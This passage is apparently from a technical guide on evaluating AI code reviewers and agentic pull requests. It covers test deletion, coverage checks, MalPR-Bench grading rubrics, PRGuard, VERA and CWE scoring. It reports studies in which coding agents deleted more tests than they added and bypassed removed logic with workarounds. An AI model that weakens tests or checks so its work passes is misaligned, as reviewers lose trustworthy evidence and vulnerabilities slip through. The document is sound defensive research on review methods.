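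An earlier study in four programming languages points the same way. In *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026) manually classified a sample of pull requests that changed tests. Of the 294 by people, 14 (4.8%) deleted tests while also changing other code, compared with 3 of the 339 involving agents (0.9%). But the study classified changes to whole test files. The invented pull request removes one test and keeps the file, so the study would probably have counted it as a modification rather than a deletion.

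These figures don't show that agents are more careful. Neither study separates harmful deletions from legitimate ones, and the Java comparison leaves out pull requests that the projects rejected. Some agent use also leaves no trace, so the human group may contain work by agents.

A low deletion rate can be a fault. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier research on Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. They also cite a benchmark in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's updated behavior. An agent that reacts only to failures will leave such tests unchanged.

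Agents sometimes delete more tests than they add. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) looked at 64 merged Java pull requests in which agents had changed both code and tests. In 41 of them, the test changes didn't increase the share of new code that the tests executed. Leaving out the pull requests where existing tests already executed all the new code, agents deleted 82 tests in this group and added 31.

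A passing test suite may be weak evidence that a change is correct, even if nobody has touched the tests. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites of 10 Java and 34 Python projects on merged pull requests by agents. After removing the agents' own test changes, they found that existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the changed lines. Executing a line is also a low standard, since a test can run a line without checking that the result is right.

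Statements that handle errors were the least likely to be tested. In Python, 82.3% of the newly added statements that raise an error never ran in any test. The ownership check ends in such a statement, `raise NotFound()`. If these rates are typical, a programmer could delete many checks of this kind without any test failing.

A missing test may also make a defect harder for a reviewer to find. In an exploratory analysis, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three automated reviewers missed defects more often when a change lacked the regression test from the project's own fix.

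### Mechanical checks for removals

Ordinary programs can find most removals without these difficulties. They can list what a change removes, compare the test results before and after it, and run the old tests on the new code. The table shows the results of these checks for five changes to the invented program, assuming only the two tests shown earlier call `download_report`.

| Change | List of removals | Tests that ran | Coverage of `download_report` | Old tests on the new code |
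|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the check and its test | Includes both | One missing | 100% before and after | One fails |
| Deletes only the test | Includes it | One missing | Falls from 100% to 80% | All pass |
| Deletes the check and points the test at report 99999 | Includes the check and the old assertion | Same as before | 100% before and after | One fails |
| Adds `preview_report` without a check | Empty | Same as before | Same as before | All pass |
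| Retires report downloads | Includes everything | Two missing | Nothing left to measure | One fails |

None of the checks in the columns catches every harmful change, and none detects that a necessary check was never written. The last row shows a legitimate deletion. The company no longer offers downloads, so the author removes the function, its address and both tests, but every mechanical check still reports something.

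**List removed tests, assertions and guards, and any new skips.** A guard is a condition that stops the program from going further, such as the ownership check. For a Python project, one command gives a rough list:

```bash
git diff -U0 main...HEAD | grep -E '^-.*(assert|raise|def test_)|^\+.*(skip|xfail)'
```

On the invented pull request, the command prints the deleted `raise NotFound()`, the name of the deleted test and its assertion. The second half of the pattern finds tests newly marked as skipped or as expected to fail. The command misses guards in other forms, such as a decorator that requires a login, so a team should add the names of its own permission functions to the pattern. It also lists code that has only moved to another file.

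The list is most useful if the reviewer receives it with the diff and must account for each item. Two deleted lines that a reviewer could easily overlook in a pull request with 40 changed files are hard to miss in a list of three items.

The team runs the test suite before and after the change and compares the coverage and the names of the tests that ran. Comparing only the totals can miss a deletion, because a pull request that deletes one test and adds five still raises the total by four. Comparing names also catches tests that stop running because of a changed setting or a renamed file, which the text search might miss.

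Coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, can be misleading here. The original `download_report` has five lines in its body, and the two tests together execute all of them. Deleting only the refusal test leaves `raise NotFound()` unexecuted, so coverage falls to 80%. Deleting the check as well leaves three lines, all executed by the remaining test, so coverage returns to 100% even though the function is now vulnerable.

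Tools that measure only the added lines, as Dipongkor and colleagues did, are no better for this purpose, because the invented pull request adds no lines. A fall in coverage is a good reason to look for a lost test, but stable coverage doesn't show that the tests still check the same behavior.

**Run the old tests on the new code.** In a separate copy of the proposed version, the team restores the test files from before the change and runs them:

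```bash
git checkout $(git merge-base main HEAD) -- tests/
pytest
```

Dipongkor and colleagues similarly reversed the agents' test changes and reran the suites, but they did so to measure coverage. On the invented pull request, the restored test fails. This method works whether the author disabled the test by deleting it, skipping it, using a mock or changing the report number. If the pull request also changes the test settings, the team should restore those too.

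The old tests should first run on the old code, to identify any that already failed. A failed assertion shows a change in behavior, but a test that can't start because the author renamed a function needs updating before it can show anything.

A test may also fail because of an intended change. When the company retires report downloads, every download address returns a 404. The old test of an ordinary download then fails, and the refusal test passes only because of the 404.

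Old tests can't help if they never run the changed code, and in Python they seem to miss it most of the time. In those cases, a team can generate new tests. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which the old and new versions of a Python program behave differently. The tool found such differences in 78.2% of the pull requests in its evaluation. Most pull requests are supposed to change behavior, so someone still has to decide which differences are mistakes. For the invented pull request, a useful test would show that report 120 used to return a 404 and now returns a file.

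A generated test that passes is weak evidence that a patch is correct. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* used generated tests to judge bug fixes, keeping a test only if it failed on the code before the fix. When the test still failed with the fix applied, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. Accepting a patch because the test passed was right only 30% of the time. About 74% of the patches in that set were defective, so the 82% is only modestly better than the result of rejecting every patch.

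**Require a reason for each removal.** The mechanical checks can't tell the invented pull request from the retirement of report downloads, because the difference lies in what the company wants. The author has to supply that information, preferably in a form that someone can check:

```text
Removed:          test_report_of_another_project_is_refused
What it protected: members of one project can't download another project's reports
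Why it can go:    require_membership already enforces this
```

This is the author's original claim about the middleware, but it now names the rule and the code that supposedly enforces it, so the separate check from the previous section can refute it. For the retired feature, the reason would be the company's decision, with a link to the record of it. For code that has moved, the reason would be the new location, and the old tests should still pass.

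A one-word reason for removing a test or check, such as "redundant", gives the reviewer nothing to verify, so the team should send it back. Someone still has to verify a detailed reason.

The rule shouldn't make deletion so tedious that authors avoid it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) examined bug fixes in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. Of the models' attempts at these fixes that passed the original tests, 33.7% still contained logic that the developer had removed. Some of those attempts may be adequate, since deletion isn't always the only solution. But models often left the old code in place and added conditions to bypass it, and a reviewer that objected to every removed line would encourage more of these workarounds.

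## Check that the reported problem is the real one

A reviewer can be right to block a change but report the wrong problem, as in the earlier example of the SQL injection warning. The author then fixes the reported problem and leaves the real flaw in place.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that handles network addresses. One call to `strncpy`, which copies text, could read beyond the end of its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged the function vulnerable, but it blamed a call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed this explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the real flaw in place.

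Such errors are common. Lu and colleagues had ten models judge the vulnerable and repaired versions of code with 114 known vulnerabilities, then compared the cause each model gave with the real one. The models gave the wrong cause in 30.3% of their correct verdicts. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) found similar or higher rates with three models that could explore the whole repository. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong explanation for 32% of the vulnerable Python functions it flagged, GLM-4.7 for 46% and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 55%. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 of them correctly. The wrong explanations often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was.

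The paired test doesn't solve this problem, because a reviewer can flag the vulnerable version for a bad reason and still approve the repaired one. Someone has to grade the explanation as well.

### A rubric for each pull request

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MalPR-Bench to do this for whole pull requests. It contains 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign ones from 44 repositories. A pull request counts as malicious if it introduces a vulnerability or leaves one open, whatever its author intended. Each benign pull request contains the complete fix for one of the malicious ones.

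The researchers wrote a rubric for every malicious pull request and froze it before grading any review. Each rubric lists the target vulnerability, the facts a review must establish, alternative wordings to accept, and nearby problems that don't count. If the researchers later changed a rubric, they regraded every review they had graded with it. Without a fixed rubric, a grader might broaden the definition of the target vulnerability to give credit to a plausible review.

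Each review of a malicious pull request gets three yes-or-no scores, and a fourth follows from them:

```text
V (verdict)         = 1 if the reviewer blocks the change
I (identification)  = 1 if the diagnosis gives the affected behavior, the missing
                        or broken security condition, and the consequence
E (evidence)        = 1 if I = 1 and the review supports the diagnosis with
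                        correct facts and locations in the code
A (attributable)    = 1 if V, I and E are all 1
```

The words "authorization issue" are too vague to earn the identification point (I). A review that describes the right flaw but denies that it affects security gets I but not E. A review that reports a different defect gets neither point, even if the defect is real, unless the rubric lists it as equivalent.

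Two language models graded I and E without being shown which system had written the review. Two people decided together on the cases where the models disagreed, and also checked some of the cases where they agreed. An error that both models made could therefore remain in the cases that the people didn't check. Because the two people never graded separately, nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

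### Scoring a production case by hand

In one of the cases, a pull request to a widely used automation platform added a way to resume a paused run of an AI agent. The user sends the run's identifier, `runId`, in the body of the request. The platform checks the user's permission for the project in the URL, but the code that loads the saved run looks it up by `runId` alone, without checking which project the run belongs to. That code is in a file the pull request doesn't change.

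A user who had obtained an identifier from another project could therefore resume that project's run, read its conversation, and answer the question the agent had left for a human. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a working attack. The flaw is in the same class, CWE-639, as the one in the invented pull request, but here nobody had ever written the ownership check.

CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, blocked the pull request over how the program displayed secrets in the user's browser. The table shows scores for that review and four invented ones.

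| Review | V | I | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit's actual review: blocks over the display of secrets | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks, with the comment "possible authorization issue in the resume endpoint" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks and explains that the lookup ignores the project, so a user can resume another project's run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks with the same explanation and cites the code that supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
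| Posts the full diagnosis with its evidence, but as a comment that doesn't block | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For E, the review has to support three claims: the user controls `runId`, the lookup has no project condition, and it ought to have one. Reviewers can easily forget the third, but the lookup would be harmless if all projects shared their runs. A similar lookup elsewhere on this platform includes the owner, which is good evidence that this one should too.

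A permission check can also be present but check the wrong thing. Sun and Meng describe a `publish` function in invenio-drafts-resources, a Python package, that calls `require_permission` before publishing a draft. The call checks only whether the user may publish drafts in general, which the default policy allows anyone to do, and not whether they may publish this one. The functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts all pass the draft to the permission check. A review that cited one of them would give the author evidence of the bug and show how to fix it.

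### Two reviewers with similar numbers of blocks

Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit and their own reviewer, PRGuard (running on DeepSeek v4-pro), on 31 malicious pull requests. CodeRabbit blocked 24 and PRGuard blocked 22, so a test of verdicts alone would rank CodeRabbit slightly higher. But PRGuard identified the target in 22 cases and CodeRabbit in 16.

The difference was largest for missing guards, which are checks that a change needed but nobody wrote. MalPR-Bench counts deleted guards separately because the diff shows them. Each reviewer blocked 9 of the 14 pull requests with missing guards. PRGuard identified the target in 9 of the 14 and CodeRabbit in 3, so at least 6 of CodeRabbit's 9 blocks were about something else. On the other 17 pull requests, each reviewer identified 13 targets.

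CodeRabbit also did worse when the necessary evidence was outside the files in the pull request. It identified none of those seven targets, compared with 16 of the 24 whose evidence was in the pull request's files.

The 31 cases come from two MalPR-Bench tiers, or groups of cases, and the results differ sharply between them. In the 19 from project histories, developers had fixed a vulnerability but left a related path open. The other 12, including the resume case, are previously unreported vulnerabilities in production code. Chen and colleagues report the totals and the production results, and CodeRabbit's results on the 19 historical cases are the difference between the two.

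| Cases | Blocks, PRGuard | Blocks, CodeRabbit | Targets, PRGuard | Targets, CodeRabbit | Attributable, PRGuard | Attributable, CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project history (19) | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Production (12) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Both (31) | 22 | 24 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 16 |

All of PRGuard's advantage comes from the production cases, which PRGuard itself found, so the set could not include any vulnerability it missed. The researchers used a language model to narrow about 890 past changes to about 80, dropping those without a protected counterpart or some other useful comparison. PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, reviewed the 80 and blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of these in the source code and built working attacks for 12.

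Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the GPT-5.5 version, which unsurprisingly identified all twelve targets. They ran the DeepSeek version separately, after freezing the rubrics. But that version uses the same prompts, stages and rules for finding code, so it probably shares some of the advantage.

The threefold difference on missing guards has the same weakness. PRGuard identified ten production targets, and only three of the twelve production flaws are not missing guards, so at least seven of the nine missing guards it identified came from the production set. On the 19 history cases, where PRGuard had no such advantage, CodeRabbit produced more attributable blocks.

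The selection of cases doesn't undermine the finding that a correct block can have the wrong diagnosis, since nobody chose the cases based on CodeRabbit's output. CodeRabbit gave the wrong diagnosis in six of its ten blocks on the production cases, but in only two of 14 on the history cases. The rate depends on the cases, so a team can't use either figure as an estimate for its own code.

### Proposing a vulnerability and then testing it

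PRGuard's method may still be useful to a team that builds or configures a reviewer. Its central idea is to let one model call propose a vulnerability and have another test whether the repository supports it. On the earlier `preview_report` change, which adds report previews without an ownership check, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before any model runs, ordinary software collects code related to the change. This includes callers, the functions the new code calls, and similar functions elsewhere, such as `download_report` with its comparison still in place.
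2. A model describes what the change does and marks anything it can't establish as unknown. It doesn't propose a vulnerability yet.
3. The software compares that description with a small knowledge base of known kinds of mistake. A match can lead it to fetch more code, for instance the counterpart of a changed function.
4. A model proposes a specific vulnerability: a member of project 7 can preview report 120, because `preview_report` never compares the report's project with the one in the address.
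5. A separate model call tests each premise against the code. Does the user choose `report_id`? Does `Report.get` filter by project? Does the middleware examine the report? The call can ask for a missing definition, but it can't propose a different vulnerability.
6. A fixed rule sets the verdict. PRGuard blocks if the code supports the whole chain, comments if a link is missing, and otherwise approves. A last model call writes the review and can't change the verdict.

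If `Report.get` turned out to return only reports from the current project, step 5 would reject the proposal. A reviewer that went straight from the diff to a verdict might not have checked what `Report.get` returns.

MalPR-Bench has two more tiers, which Chen and colleagues built from published security fixes. In one, they left one necessary check out of the fix. In the other, they removed an existing check, so the diff shows the deletion. The table shows PRGuard's results on both tiers and on the history cases.

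| Tier | Model | V | I | E | A | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project history (19) | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Project history (19) | DeepSeek | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Check left out of a fix (7) | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 7 |
| Check left out of a fix (7) | DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Existing check removed (37) | GPT-5.5 | 26 | 37 | 26 | 26 | 3 of 37 |
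| Existing check removed (37) | DeepSeek | 33 | 37 | 34 | 33 | 3 of 37 |

Both models identified all 37 targets when the diff showed the removed check, but fewer than half when a fix left out a check. A reviewer can also describe the right flaw without blocking the change, as GPT-5.5 did in 11 of the 37 cases. A test that scored only the verdict would count these as misses, although the author could see the problem in the comments.

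There were false alarms on five of the 50 pull requests with GPT-5.5 and on four with DeepSeek. Four of 50 is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, an 8% rate would wrongly block about 78. The rate on ordinary work might well be lower, since all 50 pull requests edit security code. CodeRabbit blocked none of the pull requests it reviewed, but it reviewed only six, which is too few for a comparison.

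Chen and colleagues also ran PRGuard with less information on the 19 history cases:

| What PRGuard received | GPT-5.5: V, I, E | DeepSeek: V, I, E |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 9, 13, 6 | 10, 10, 6 |
| Changed files, direct callers and callees, knowledge base | 9, 14, 11 | 12, 11, 10 |
| All collected code, no knowledge base | 12, 13, 11 | 11, 11, 10 |
| Everything | 13, 14, 12 | 12, 12, 10 |

The extra material hardly changed how many flaws PRGuard identified but nearly doubled the number it could support with evidence. The rows differ in several ways, so they can't show which part of the design helped. The knowledge base probably contributed little, because adding it in the last row improved no score by more than one case.

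With the full system, GPT-5.5 blocked six of 12 pull requests with missing guards, up from one, and DeepSeek blocked five, up from none. But these are counts of verdicts, a measure that Chen and colleagues distrust. Seven of the 12 are the cases where a fix left out a check. Of those seven, each model blocked four but identified the target problem in only three.

A general coding agent can miss the real problem even with free access to the repository. A commercial Codex agent reviewed seven of the malicious pull requests twice each, with no limit on how much code it could search. In four of them, the evidence was in the changed files, and the agent identified three of the four targets. In the other three, the evidence was in a counterpart elsewhere that had no direct link to the change. The agent blocked those pull requests in four of six runs but never identified the target. Seven hand-picked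 cases can't establish how often this happens, but the result is a good reason for a team to include cases with unlinked evidence in its own test.

Verdicts also varied more between runs than diagnoses did. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 reviews, DeepSeek's verdict changed in 25% of them and its identification of the target changed in 7%. All the main results come from a single run, so differences of one or two cases mean little.

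### Auditing an explanation without knowing the answer

MalPR-Bench can grade a diagnosis because the researchers already know the flaw. In daily use nobody does. VERA, the eight-stage audit from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, instead checks whether an explanation agrees with the code and with itself. One of the paper's examples, somewhat simplified, is this:

```c
cache_remove(cache, key);       /* removes entry e */
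if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e);
    audit_log(key, e->name);
}
```

The last call, to `audit_log`, uses `e` after the program has freed it. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment and wrongly identified `cache_remove` as the function that freed `e`. `cache_remove` only deletes the key from an index. A developer who followed the model's explanation would swap the first two lines and leave the faulty call in place.

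VERA makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, each step on each path through the code, the rule the code breaks, and the verdict. The eight stages then check the record.

| Stage | What the record must satisfy | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | It lists the relevant variables and operations and invents none | Program |
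| 2. Assumptions | Its claims rest on code that the model received | Model |
| 3. Paths | Every step belongs to a path that the record declares | Program |
| 4. Reachability | No step relies on code that can never run | Program |
| 5. Coverage | It doesn't skip operations on a variable it follows | Program |
| 6. State changes | Each operation has the stated effect, in the right order | Program |
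| 7. Aliases | If two names refer to the same memory, releasing one releases both | Model |
| 8. Verdict | The conclusion follows from the steps | Program and model |

In the example, stage 1 reports that the record omits `free(e)` and the later use of `e->name`. Stage 2 should flag the assumption that `cache_remove` releases `e`, and stage 6 finds no support for it in the code. VERA then gives the record one of four results: no error, minor errors (such as a claim about a function the model couldn't see), major errors, or an incomplete record.

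The usual method is to have one model read the whole explanation and give an overall judgment. In cases where VERA's mechanical checks found an error, that model found none 86.8% of the time.

That figure probably exaggerates the judge's weakness. The single judge read free prose while VERA checked structured records, so the two texts may not have contained the same errors. The comparison also assumes that VERA is always right. Some of the errors VERA reports are bookkeeping errors, such as a variable missing from the list, which a judge might reasonably ignore.

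In a second, fairer test, the researchers inserted known errors into the records, then gave the same records to VERA and to models that judged all eight stages themselves. VERA and Mistral Large found every wrong state change that had been inserted, while GPT-4.1 found between none and half of them, depending on the class of vulnerability. Mistral Large also found 94% to 100% of the scope and coverage errors, compared with 53% to 71% for VERA, and raised almost no false alarms there. But on paths, reachability and verdicts, Mistral Large's false-alarm rate was 9% to 26%, far above VERA's. Which model does the judging can therefore matter as much as whether a model or a program does it.

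Stage 2 is the most relevant to pull requests, because the claim that other code already performs the check is this kind of assumption. It is also one of the weakest stages, finding only 20% to 47% of the inserted assumptions with GPT-4.1.

The researchers then audited the records of six models and compared those with correct and incorrect verdicts.

| Stage that found an error | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
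|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

Errors were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues and of Sun and Meng, who compared explanations with the known flaw. But the table could also mean that many of the errors VERA finds have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

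A team can't use these checks to sort right verdicts from wrong ones. If it threw out every record with an error, it would lose correct findings about as often as false alarms. The checks are more useful for showing a developer which step of an explanation to distrust.

VERA covers only five classes of memory and resource errors in C and C++. A team that reviews permissions could borrow the idea of a structured record, though VERA's results say nothing about how well it would work there. For the invented pull request, the record might look like this:

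```text
User controls:    report_id, from the address
Record reached:   report = Report.get(report_id)
Check needed:     report.project_id == project_id
Why it's needed:  the old code had it, and the deleted test expected it
Checks that run:  require_membership, which never examines the report
Consequence:      a member of project 7 receives report 120
```

A program can confirm that the quoted lines exist, and a person can see at once which field to question.

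### How to grade the explanations

The procedure below adapts the one behind MalPR-Bench to a team's own cases.

1. Write a rubric for each defective change before running any reviewer. For the invented pull request, the target is that `download_report` no longer checks that the report belongs to the project in the address, so members of one project can read another's reports. The review must also show that the middleware doesn't make this check.
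2. List the near misses that get no credit, such as a missing membership check, SQL injection, or a complaint about the deleted test that never mentions access to other projects' reports.
3. Freeze the rubric. If a review reveals a mistake in it, correct it and regrade every review of that case.
4. Decide in advance what counts as a block. Chen and colleagues counted any security finding that CodeRabbit rated Critical or Major.
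5. Hide the reviewer's name, then grade I and E as separate yes-or-no questions. For each yes, the grader must quote the sentence in the review that earns it.
6. Count any block of the repaired version as a false alarm. If the comment on the repaired version repeats the target flaw, look again at the credit for the defective one.
7. Report V, I, E and A separately, and give missing checks their own row.

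It also helps to record why a diagnosis failed. *VulInstruct* (2025) reports on 50 cases in which ReVD, another detector, gave the right verdict with the wrong explanation. ReVD named an entirely wrong class of vulnerability in 30% of them, confused the class with a similar one in another 20%, gave too vague an explanation in 26%, and misdescribed how an attack would work in 14%. A team can reduce vagueness by requiring a fuller diagnosis, but a reviewer that keeps naming the wrong class needs the tests in the next section.

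### How to check a model used as grader

Grading several runs of every case by hand takes a long time, so most teams will want a model to do it. They should ask it a narrow question. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three experts and three model graders judged whether 100 reviews had raised particular known issues. Every pair of graders had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.71 and 0.87. When a model had to choose the better of two reviews, its kappa with human preferences was only 0.53 to 0.62. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that model graders agreed with experienced developers better than measures of shared wording did.

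The grader should be a different model from the one under test, because a model might favour its own way of reasoning. Sun and Meng used GPT-4.1 to grade three other models, then had two security researchers grade 50 of the same cases. GPT-4.1's grades matched one researcher's 96% of the time and the other's 94%, slightly more often than the two researchers' grades matched each other.

A useless grader can still have high overall agreement with humans. If only ten of 100 comments identify the target, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time. The sample that humans check should therefore contain about as many accepted diagnoses as rejected ones, and the people grading it shouldn't see the model's answers. Lu and colleagues checked 200 of each. GPT-5 was wrong on 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches, so it was somewhat too strict, and their figure of 30.3%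 may be slightly too high.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the grader agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and in both disagreements it had rejected a correct finding. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 87% to 99%, so the researchers also checked every finding the grader had accepted in the whole study. They found one that it should have rejected. This extra check is sensible whenever there are few enough accepted findings to read.

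A team can also test the grader with deliberate errors, as the researchers did with VERA. It starts with a review that deserves full marks, such as the attributable block of the invented pull request, and makes one change at a time:

| Change to the review | Correct grade |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing its meaning | I = 1, E = 1 |
| Replace `download_report` with `list_reports` | I = 0, E = 0 |
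| Say that the code no longer checks the user's membership | I = 0, E = 0 |
| Delete the sentence about what `require_membership` checks | I = 1, E = 0 |
| Say that the middleware does check the report's project | I = 0, E = 0 |

The altered reviews sound as confident as the original, so a grader that rewards fluent writing will give several of them full marks. If it does, the team should fix the grader's instructions and regrade everything before comparing any reviewers.

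## Check which vulnerability classes the reviewer looks for

A reviewer that names the wrong vulnerability class may have identified the flaw but mislabelled it, or it may never have checked for that kind of flaw. The table shows four such errors on the invented pull request, which lets members of one project download another project's reports.

| Error | What the review looks like | How to recognise it |
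|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for the right defect | Explains the missing ownership check but calls it an authentication flaw | The explanation is correct without the label |
| Familiar class in place of the real one | Reports SQL injection in `Report.get` | The same few classes turn up in reviews of very different flaws |
| Search narrowed by a prompt, title or checklist | Finds no SQL injection, as instructed, and stops | The reviewer finds the flaw once the instruction is gone |
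| Class excluded by design | Says nothing, because the tool only has rules for injection | The reviewer misses even the plainest example of the class |

A wrong label costs little if the author reads the explanation. The other three errors leave the flaw in place.

### Three ways to score the class

MITRE arranges the entries of the CWE in a hierarchy, with broad weaknesses at the top and specific ones below. This is part of the branch that contains the invented flaw:

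```text
CWE-284  Improper access control
├─ CWE-287  Improper authentication
└─ CWE-285  Improper authorization
   ├─ CWE-862  Missing authorization
   └─ CWE-863  Incorrect authorization
      └─ CWE-639  Authorization bypass through user-controlled key
```

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization decides what that user may do. If a flaw is recorded as CWE-639, a type of authorization bypass, exact matching gives the reviewer credit only for reporting that number. Parent-level matching accepts any entry under the same broader entry, which could be CWE-285 in this case. Root-cause matching ignores the number and compares the reviewer's explanation with the actual cause.

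| Diagnosis of the invented pull request | Exact | Parent (CWE-285) | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-639: `download_report` no longer compares the report's project with the one in the address | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-862, with the same explanation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same explanation without a number | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CWE-863: the middleware doesn't check the user's membership | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CWE-639: `list_reports` doesn't filter by project | 1 | 1 | 0 |
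| CWE-89: `Report.get` allows SQL injection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact matching rejects CWE-862, although "missing authorization" fairly describes code whose check was just removed. Parent-level matching accepts it, but also accepts the false complaint about the middleware. Its results depend on which parent the tester picks. With CWE-863 as the parent, CWE-862 would fail again, and with CWE-284, a reviewer could get credit for complaining that the page doesn't require a login.

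Simplified versions of the CWE hierarchy cause further problems. *MulVul* (2026) describes a detector that sorts vulnerabilities into broad categories and specific types, with CWE-119 (buffer overflow) and CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read) as separate types. In MITRE's hierarchy, CWE-125 is a kind of CWE-119, so a model that answers CWE-119 for an out-of-bounds read is imprecise but not wrong. The prompt in *VulnLLM-R* (2025) requires the model to name only the most probable class for each vulnerable function. This prevents a model from getting credit by listing many guesses, but it makes the score depend on choosing between classes that mean nearly the same thing.

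Root-cause matching is the best basis for credit, because the cause determines the repair. Lu and colleagues rejected an explanation if it blamed a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential step, or was too general to connect with the code. Such an explanation earns no credit even if its number is correct, and a block can be attributable without a number.

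The numbers are still worth recording because they show which wrong classes the reviewer names. *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025) counts answers that name the class in question separately from those that name an irrelevant one. A team could add a column for closely related classes. A reviewer that often confuses CWE-862 with CWE-639 may only need a clearer glossary, but one that keeps answering "SQL injection" has a more serious problem.

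### Common classes in place of rare ones

Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *VULREAD* that models often explain a rare vulnerability as a more common or closely related one. In one of their examples, a function had a memory leak (CWE-401), where the program never releases some memory it no longer needs. R2Vul, a model trained to explain vulnerabilities, correctly judged the function vulnerable but reported CWE-763, which the paper calls "use-after-free". In MITRE's catalogue, CWE-763 is the release of an invalid pointer and use after free is CWE-416, so either the model or the paper has mixed up the two.

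Neither is the real flaw, which is a memory leak. A developer who thought the code had a use-after-free would probably make the program release the memory later or less often, which would not fix the leak and could make it worse. Scoring by parent category could hide this error, because CWE-401 and CWE-763 both fall under CWE-404, improper release of resources.

In a test set drawn from a collection with 267 classes, R2Vul flagged 90% of the vulnerable functions. Its F1 score was 0.69 for deciding whether a function was vulnerable, but only 0.07 for giving the class number, pooled over all functions. Exact matching exaggerates the gap, because with so many classes a reasonable near-synonym often counts as an error. It's unclear from these scores how many errors were wrong diagnoses and how many were correct diagnoses with the wrong label.

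Mukhtar and colleagues' remedy, VulReaD, uses a database that links names and operations in code to 13 broad groups of vulnerabilities, such as access control and memory management, and links those groups to CWE numbers. They used the database to train small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and to give the models relevant entries during each review. On the same collection, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.25 for the class and 0.77 for the verdict, compared with 0.07 and 0.64 without the database.

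That is a clear improvement, but the class was still usually wrong, and the database sometimes returned so many candidates that the model listed them all as possible. A team with a larger model can also start from what the code handles, without training anything.

### What changes when the prompt names the class

The earlier figure from Lu and colleagues, that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with the wrong cause, combines results from two prompts. One prompt gave only the code and its context, and the other also named the real vulnerability's class and asked whether the code had a flaw of that class. Each of the ten models reviewed all 228 code samples, half vulnerable and half repaired, with both prompts.

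| Result, out of 2,280 reviews per prompt | Class not named | Class named |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 1,172 (51%) | 1,222 (54%) |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong cause | 406 | 319 |
| Correct verdicts with the right cause | 766 (34%) | 903 (40%) |

Naming the class reduced the share of correct verdicts with a wrong cause from 34.6% to 26.1%. Verdict accuracy hardly improved and stayed close to chance. So the hint mostly helped the models explain the code. Even with it, they got both the verdict and the cause right in only 40% of reviews.

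The benefit varied by class. For null-pointer errors, the share of all explanations that didn't match the real cause fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. It fell from 63.7% to 57.7% for out-of-bounds reads, barely changed for out-of-bounds writes, and stayed at 55.8% for integer overflow, though that class had only six vulnerabilities.

Naming the class also made some models less sensitive to superficial changes. Lu and colleagues took 100 small synthetic programs, renamed variables, and added code that never runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for its explanations fell from 0.69 to 0.23 when the class wasn't named, but only from 0.96 to 0.80 when it was. But Qwen2.5 7B did worse when the class was named, both before and after the changes.

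A hint can also cause misses. On another set of 114 code samples, where a detection counted only if the model identified the correct cause, naming the vulnerability class cut Qwen3-8B's recall from 54% to 43% but raised its precision from 53% to 92%. Naming the class also cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall from 70% to 61% with a simple prompt, though that difference is five functions and could be chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, naming the class raised Claude's recall from 72% to 77%.

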